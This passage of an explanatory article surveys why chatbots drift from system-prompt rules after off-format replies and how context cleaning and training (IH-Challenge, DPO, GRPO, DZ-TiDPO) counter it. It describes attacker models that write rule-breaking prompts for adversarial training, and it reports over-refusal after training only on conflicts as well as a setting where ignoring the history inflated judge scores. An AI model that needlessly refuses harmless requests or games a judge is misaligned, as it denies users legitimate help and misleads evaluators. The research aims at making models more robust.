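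OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, written for a 2025 model, notes that the model may gradually stop following a system prompt's instructions about Markdown, a simple way of marking headings and lists. It recommends repeating those instructions every three to five user messages. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, written for a newer model, recommends starting with the smallest prompt that works instead of carrying over every old instruction, so developers should check whether their old reminders are still useful.

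### Keeping a list of active rules

Reminders can also be part of every turn. Zhu and Yuan tested a method called Structured State Anchoring. The software inserts a labeled list of the active rules at each turn, rewords them as conditions it can check, and makes the model retry up to twice if a reply fails a check.

At turn 12, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate was 54.0% without help, 65.6% with a plain reminder and 78.4% with the full method. Three other models, which already scored 88% or more, gained between 2.4 and 8 points. Gemini's 24.4-point gain is the best case, and its exact size is uncertain. The benchmark has only 25 conversations per model at each depth, so success rates should be multiples of 4%, but none of Gemini's three scores is.

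Inserting the list accounted for about 62% of the improvement and used 13% more tokens. Rewording the rules accounted for 14%, and checking and retrying accounted for the rest. With the full method, GPT-5.4 took about a third longer to answer, while Gemini took more than twice as long because it needed more retries.

The list has to be correct. When the user had changed or canceled a rule but the list still contained the old one, models followed the old rule in 26 of 35 tests. They did so in 1 of 35 tests without a list, and in none with an updated list. A system prompt changes less often than a user's wishes, but it may let the user choose some things, such as the language. If a car-sales chatbot's list includes "answer in English," a customer who has switched to Spanish may get English again.

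Asking the model to maintain a list of the active rules can reduce compliance. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had to write out the active rules before each answer. Its lists were correct only 0.3% of the time, and it followed the rules less often than in an ordinary chat. A larger model might do better, but a developer can have the software copy the rules from the system prompt instead.

### Repeating the rules and removing bad replies

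If reminders fade because bad examples remain, removing the examples as well should help. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* again provides the closest test. Its software compiled the user's requirements and checked the earlier replies against them. One version added this analysis to the conversation and left the replies in place. The other deleted the conversation and started again from the requirements, the work that had passed the check and the latest user message.

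With GPT-5-mini, on problems that it had usually failed with the full history, deleting the replies seemed to help:

| Task | Full history | Analysis added | Analysis added, replies deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 15.8% | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Database | 4.0% | 32.0% | 48.0% |

But each figure comes from a single run on a small set. In a larger comparison with three other models, deletion improved the average by only 0.2 to 1.4 points. Most of the benefit came from stating the requirements clearly.

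The result might be different for tone and format. When a model has misinterpreted a request, restating it clearly can correct the error. A model that copies the emoji in its earlier replies may have interpreted the rule correctly, so repeating the rule might help less. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which an ordinary chatbot and a system that stored standing instructions separately from old replies both had to begin every answer with the letter "r." Both failed at turn 4, and only the system with separate storage complied at turn 10. One conversation is too little evidence to establish that the separation made the difference.

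### Correcting a reply before storing it

It is simpler to keep bad examples out of the history in the first place. Software can check each reply before the visitor sees it and replace any that breaks a rule. The corrected version must also replace the original in the history, or the model will still read the original at the next turn.

The earlier two-state example shows how much this could matter. That chatbot breaks a rule 2% of the time after a compliant reply and 95% of the time after a violation, which leads to violations in about 29% of replies. Suppose that a checker catches 80% of the violations and always corrects them successfully. If the originals stay in the history, visitors see violations in 5.7% of replies. If the corrections replace them, the share $v$ of stored replies that break the rule settles where

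$$v = 0.2\,[\,0.02\,(1 - v) + 0.95\,v\,]$$

which gives $v \approx 0.5\%$. The same checker is over ten times more effective because it also stops most violations from causing others. The advantage would be much smaller for a chatbot that recovers quickly by itself.

The visitor has to wait for the whole reply instead of watching it appear word by word, and longer still if a judge model checks the style. If the model regenerates the reply from the same context, it may fail again for the same reason. A better second attempt might use a separate model that receives only the rules and the faulty reply. If that fails too, the software needs a fallback, such as deleting the emoji.

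Correcting the text doesn't undo an action. If the chatbot has renewed the wrong book, changing its message to name the right one would hide the error from both the visitor and the model.

### Preventing violations during generation

For strict formats, software can prevent a violation while the model writes. This is constrained decoding. Before the model picks each token, the software sets the probability of every forbidden one to zero and rescales the others:

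$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{y \in A} p(y)} \quad \text{for } x \in A$$

where $A$ is the set of allowed tokens. Suppose that after "The printer is working" the model gives an emoji 60%, a period 30% and a comma 10%. With emoji forbidden, the period rises to 75% and the comma to 25%. A history full of emoji can make an emoji more likely, but it can't get one past the filter.

The filter can't control tone, so a chatbot blocked from using emoji may write "PARTY TIME" instead. A two-sentence limit is hard to enforce with a filter, because the model can use commas to join several thoughts into one sentence. The developer also needs a service that supports this kind of filter.

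### Choosing remedies for the help desk

After the excited reply about the printer at turn 3, the library has several options:

| Remedy | What the model reads at turn 4 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the forum post | The excited reply, without its source | Details that the reply left out |
| Summarize earlier replies | The forum post and plain summaries | An extra model call and some lost detail |
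| Repeat the rules | The post, the reply and the rules again | A few more tokens at every turn |
| Correct the reply at turn 3 | The post and a compliant reply | A short delay and sometimes an extra model call |
| Block emoji | The post and a reply without emoji | Little, but it doesn't stop shouting or long replies |

The library's two rules are short enough to repeat with every question. A program could check each reply's sentence count and emoji, and the software could correct any reply that breaks a rule before storing it. These steps would keep the chatbot's own replies from becoming bad examples. The forum post would still be in the context, so the software could also replace it with a plain note of the facts.

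Deleting the post entirely could make the next question hard to answer. If the visitor asks "is that per side or per sheet?", the chatbot has to identify what "that" refers to and may have to reread the post. Deleting a list of borrowed books would leave it unable to act on "renew the second one". The software can avoid this by leaving a plain version in the conversation and storing the original outside the context, where the chatbot can retrieve it.

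## Training models to keep to the system prompt

Cleaning the context has to be repeated in every conversation because it leaves the model as easily swayed as before, whereas training changes the model itself. Training can teach a model to imitate good replies, to prefer a better reply to a worse one, or to earn a reward calculated by a program or another model. The results of all these methods depend heavily on the training conversations, which rarely include earlier replies that broke the rules.

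### Realistic system prompts

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues trained models to follow their instruction hierarchy, using supervised fine-tuning (imitation of good replies) and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Mu and colleagues note that Wallace's team published few details of its data or models.

Mu and colleagues made training data from the custom chatbots they had collected, using 1,850 system prompts for training and 14 for testing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the rules in each prompt, then wrote user messages that either fit the rules or conflicted with them. For example, one message asks the chatbot Carlos the Duck for his name, and another orders him to speak English. The data includes messages that fit the rules because a model that saw only conflicts could learn to refuse everything. The researchers report that realistic training data improved compliance considerably, but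 conclude that current techniques still can't ensure it.

This procedure varies the user's requests but not the assistant's earlier replies. One of their tests comes closer to a contaminated history. In each of its 504 cases, 5, 10 or 20 demonstrations of an unrelated task, such as translation, precede the final reply. In half of the cases, the demonstrations are earlier exchanges between the user and the assistant. The assistant's replies in those exchanges are off-format because the system prompt tells it to stay on its own task.

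### OpenAI's IH-Challenge

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) describes a public dataset for training models on the instruction hierarchy. The dataset uses OpenAI's ranking of system, developer, user and tool messages, in which an instruction applies only if some reply can satisfy it without breaking a higher-ranking one.

Each task contains a high-ranking instruction, a placeholder for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that grades the reply. In OpenAI's example, the instruction is to answer only "Yes" or "No." Other tasks forbid emoji, require valid JSON, or combine up to six such rules. The rules are simple so that failures reflect the conflict between the messages rather than the difficulty of the task. Grading by program also removes the risk that the model learns to fool a judge.

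During training, a second model fills the gap in the conversation with a message meant to make the model being trained break the rule. It tests the message on that model and revises it, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model being trained then answers the final message several times, and training makes the replies that followed the rule more likely. The attacks get harder as the model improves because they are tested against its latest version.

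Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way. Its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. These are some of the results:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer message | 86% | 86% |
| Rules in the system prompt, no conflict | 92% | 96% |
| Mu and colleagues' unrelated demonstrations | 88% | 95% |

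The first three tests use multi-turn conversations from people who had tried to make earlier OpenAI models fail, so the training generalized to material much less artificial than the training tasks.

But the training tasks, as Guo and colleagues describe them, contain no off-format assistant turns. The attacker writes a single lower-ranking message and could at most paste an invented conversation into it. The model therefore doesn't practice disregarding its own bad replies, and the ranking doesn't cover them either.

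The last row of the table is the best sign that the training helps anyway. Failures on the unrelated demonstrations fell from 12% to 5%. Half of those cases include assistant turns, but the score combines both halves, so the gain could have come mainly from the cases that put every demonstration into one user message.

Training also made repeating the rules less useful. For the original GPT-5 Mini, repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the conflicting message improved robustness but slightly reduced ability. For the trained model, extra safeguards of this kind improved robustness less and reduced ability more, and some lowered both scores.

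### Preference training and contrary replies

Preference training could use contaminated histories directly. The most common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from pairs of replies to the same conversation $c$, a better one $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$. It adjusts the model to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid c)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid c)}\right]\right)$$

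Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The quantity falls when the better reply becomes more likely than it was under the frozen copy and the worse reply becomes less likely.

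For the library, $c$ could be the conversation up to turn 4, including the excited reply about the printer. The better reply would answer the next question in two plain sentences, and the worse one would use capitals and emoji. The library could easily collect bad replies by letting the chatbot answer after a contaminated history.

Camassa and Shiller provide indirect evidence that preference training helps. They ran their contrary-reply tests on three released versions of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, each from a later stage of training. The first had only supervised fine-tuning, the second added DPO, and the final one added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

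| Stage | Fixed output, one contrary turn | Fixed output, average | Full replies, one contrary turn | Full replies, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| With DPO | 85% | 11% | 94% | 22% |
| With reinforcement learning | About the same | 11% | About the same | 22% |

DPO helped much more after one contrary reply than after many. With full replies, it raised the odds of following the instruction after one contrary turn from about 0.4:1 to about 16:1, but compliance still fell to 50% or below by the third. This resembles the earlier odds example, where better starting odds delayed the drop in compliance by only a turn or two. To keep following the instruction for longer, a model has to give each contrary reply less weight, and OLMo's preference training apparently did little to reduce that weight.

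The comparison covers only one model family, with the instruction in a user message. We also can't tell from it which of the preference pairs helped. The last stage added nothing, but that isn't evidence against reinforcement learning in general, because reinforcement learning worked well in IH-Challenge, where the reward depended on resolving a conflict.

### Rewards for ignoring distractions

Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-8B to ignore stray instructions in a text. They generated 2,000 training examples like the benchmark's tests and rewarded each answer according to the share of the benchmark's five criteria it met. An answer that ignored two distractors but followed the third still received 0.8. The benchmark's all-or-nothing scoring would have given it zero, leaving the model less to learn from.

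The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its usual score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose four answers earn 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.75, so their scores are about 1.1, 0.2, 0.2 and −1.6. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and hardly changes the other two. An answer that earned 0.8 would have scored much higher if the others had earned 0.4. Because the method compares each answer with the others in its group, it needs no separate model to estimate how hard each prompt is.

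The pass rate rose 15.5 percentage points, from 60.0% to 75.5%, when the real task was in the system prompt. It rose 12 points when the task and the text shared a user message, which was the only arrangement in the training data. When the text came in an earlier user message, the arrangement most like a continuing conversation, the gain was only 2.9 points. The training and test examples came from the same process and the same list of about 40 distractors, so the gains may be smaller for new kinds of stray instructions.

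Su and colleagues argue that the training worked by making distracted answers less natural for the model. They measure this by dividing the perplexity of bad answers by that of good ones, but training raised this ratio only from 1.45 to 1.51. The smallest Qwen3 model has a higher ratio, 2.24, yet passed fewer tests on average (66% against the trained model's 69%). Something else must account for much of the improvement.

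Lee and colleagues rewarded their models for finding the useful part of a noisy context. Each training example contains a question, either alone or with distractors, a helpful hint, or both. One reward depends on the final answer. A second, called the rationale-aware reward, depends on whether the model copies or paraphrases the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning, which a judge compares with the correct source. Without the second reward, a model that follows a distractor but guesses correctly earns as much as one that uses the right source.

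These are the average scores across their 11 tests when the context contained an irrelevant chat:

| Training | Qwen3 4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 34.8 | 23.0 | 49.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.7 | 17.4 | 34.6 |
| Reward for the answer | 39.2 | 21.6 | 50.3 |
| Reward for the answer and the source | 40.8 | 26.5 | 50.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset made all three models much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases existing abilities. Rewarding the source helped most where rewarding only the answer had failed, and it barely helped the largest model. In the shop simulation, the combined reward raised Qwen3 4B from 35.6 to 42.6 but raised Qwen3 30B only from 39.8 to 41.2.

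These scores don't measure compliance with a system prompt, but developers could adapt the reward so that the model has to quote the relevant rule before it replies. That might not be enough, since most of the models that broke a rule in Zhu and Yuan's tests could still state it. The reward would also have to depend on whether the reply obeyed the rule.

### Breaking a habit set by the history

*Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) addresses a model's tendency to continue an old pattern after the user has asked for something new. Its method, DZ-TiDPO, changes both the preference training and the model's attention.

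In each training pair, the better reply is the one a person gave at the current turn of a long conversation. Most of the worse replies come from at least five turns earlier and are similar enough in topic to conflict with the current one. Training gives more weight to recent turns so that the model learns to favor the present state of the conversation.

The change to attention protects the system prompt and penalizes older conversation. Before the model converts its attention scores into weights, the software adds

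$$B = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for tokens in the system prompt} \\ -\lambda\,\dfrac{\Delta}{\tau} & \text{for tokens in the conversation} \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance in turns, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 8. This multiplies a token's weight, relative to the system prompt's, by $e^{B}$. Text from one turn back keeps 94% of its relative weight, text from eight turns back keeps 61%, and text from forty turns back keeps 8%. A "dynamic" version makes $\tau$ smaller when the latest message closely resembles an earlier one, on the theory that similar messages are more likely to contradict each other.

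In one of Liao's tests, the model builds up a habit over about 20,000 tokens and then has to break it. In the JSON version, it writes thousands of lines of log entries as JSON and is then told to produce a Markdown table. The starting model, Phi-3.5-mini, made the switch in 25% of cases. The rate was 30% after standard DPO and 55% after DZ-TiDPO, or 60% with the dynamic version.

There were only 20 JSON cases, so 25% and 55% are 5 and 11 successes. The 95% margin of error on that 30-point difference is about 29 points, so the trained model is probably better than the starting model on these cases, but how much better is very uncertain. Across all seven kinds of habit, successes rose from 93 to 104 out of 140, and six of the eleven extra successes were JSON cases. The model could already change style before training, switching from Shakespearean English to modern slang in all 20 cases, and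 it did so in 19 afterward.

The test resembles a user changing the rules more than a history that violates a system prompt. The earlier replies followed the rule in force at the time, and the new instruction comes last, where models follow it most readily. In the library, the rule comes first and the replies that break it come afterward.

The attention penalty would also do little to help the library. At turn 6, the three excited replies are one, two and three turns back, so they keep 94%, 88% and 83% of their relative weight. The two good replies, from turns 1 and 2, keep only 73% and 78%. A penalty based on age weakens the good examples more than the bad ones whenever the violations are recent. The dynamic version or the preference training might still help.

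### The cost of resisting too much

A model that has learned to discount its context might also discount things it needs, such as a user's change of mind, a sample reply to imitate or a fact from earlier in the conversation. IH-Challenge provides the clearest evidence of this risk. Its training data include harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as asking for a password that the system prompt says is not confidential, and the model loses the reward if it refuses. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out and trained only on conflicts, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the average score on tests of needless refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

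Even with those tasks included, GPT-5 Mini's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model in ChatGPT-like conversations fell from 71% to 66% after training, and a score for how well its style matched users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its science and math results hardly changed. Any narrow training might make a model's style less pleasant, so these losses aren't necessarily due to its resistance.

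DZ-TiDPO favors the latest message, so, as expected, it mostly adapted when Liao had a user switch between veganism and meat at every turn. It failed when the user asked for a burger and it suggested a vegan one, apparently because the software didn't detect that "burger" contradicted the earlier vegan preference.

Refinements are riskier for the dynamic version. If a user says "I like fruit" and later mentions Gala apples, the dynamic version may treat these similar but compatible statements as a conflict and reduce the weight of the first. Protecting the system prompt can also go too far. In a chat about playing softball, a user asked whether the model was left- or right-handed. The trained model replied that it wasn't human and had no hands, while the original played along. Liao attributes this to the generic identity in the protected system prompt overriding the persona set up in the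 conversation.

Liao also tested whether the model could recall a fact from the first message after up to 8,000 tokens, and it did in all 15 cases. But those tokens came in long turns of about 1,500 tokens each, so the fact was only about five turns back and kept roughly 73% of its relative weight. In a chat of fifty short turns, it would keep less than 5%, so the test is weak evidence of recall in ordinary conversations.

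A model's resistance score can improve when it ignores the conversation history entirely. When Liao raised $\lambda$ to 0.9, the share of replies that a judge preferred to the original model's rose after an earlier dip. Liao attributes this to the model treating the history as if it were empty, combined with the judge's bias towards replies that address only the latest message. Without a separate test of memory, this setting, the strongest, would have looked successful.

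Su and colleagues' training left general instruction-following intact, with scores rising from 28.6% to 29.3% on IFBench and from 82.1% to 83.0% on IFEval. Those tests don't check whether the model still uses instructions in a text when the user wants it to, such as when the user asks it to explain the steps on a library's printing page. Lee and colleagues' extra reward somewhat reduces the risk of losing this ability, because the model has to find and use part of the context to earn it.

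None of these studies tested whether a trained model can still learn from useful examples. A model that had learned to disregard all earlier replies would also disregard any sample replies that a developer had inserted. A training set for contaminated histories would need conversations that make such a shortcut fail:

| Training conversation | Copy earlier replies | Ignore earlier replies | Obey the rules and use the rest |
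|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji forbidden, earlier replies full of emoji | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| No rule about style, sample replies to imitate | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Emoji forbidden, answer depends on a fact in an emoji-filled reply | Fails | Fails | Passes |

If training used only the first kind of conversation, a model could earn full reward by ignoring its history. It would lose reward for doing so in the other two kinds, which serve much the same purpose as the harmless passwords in IH-Challenge. A program could grade the first kind by checking for emoji and the third by checking for a known fact, such as the price of ten cents a page. The second kind would usually need a judge model to decide whether a reply matches the samples.
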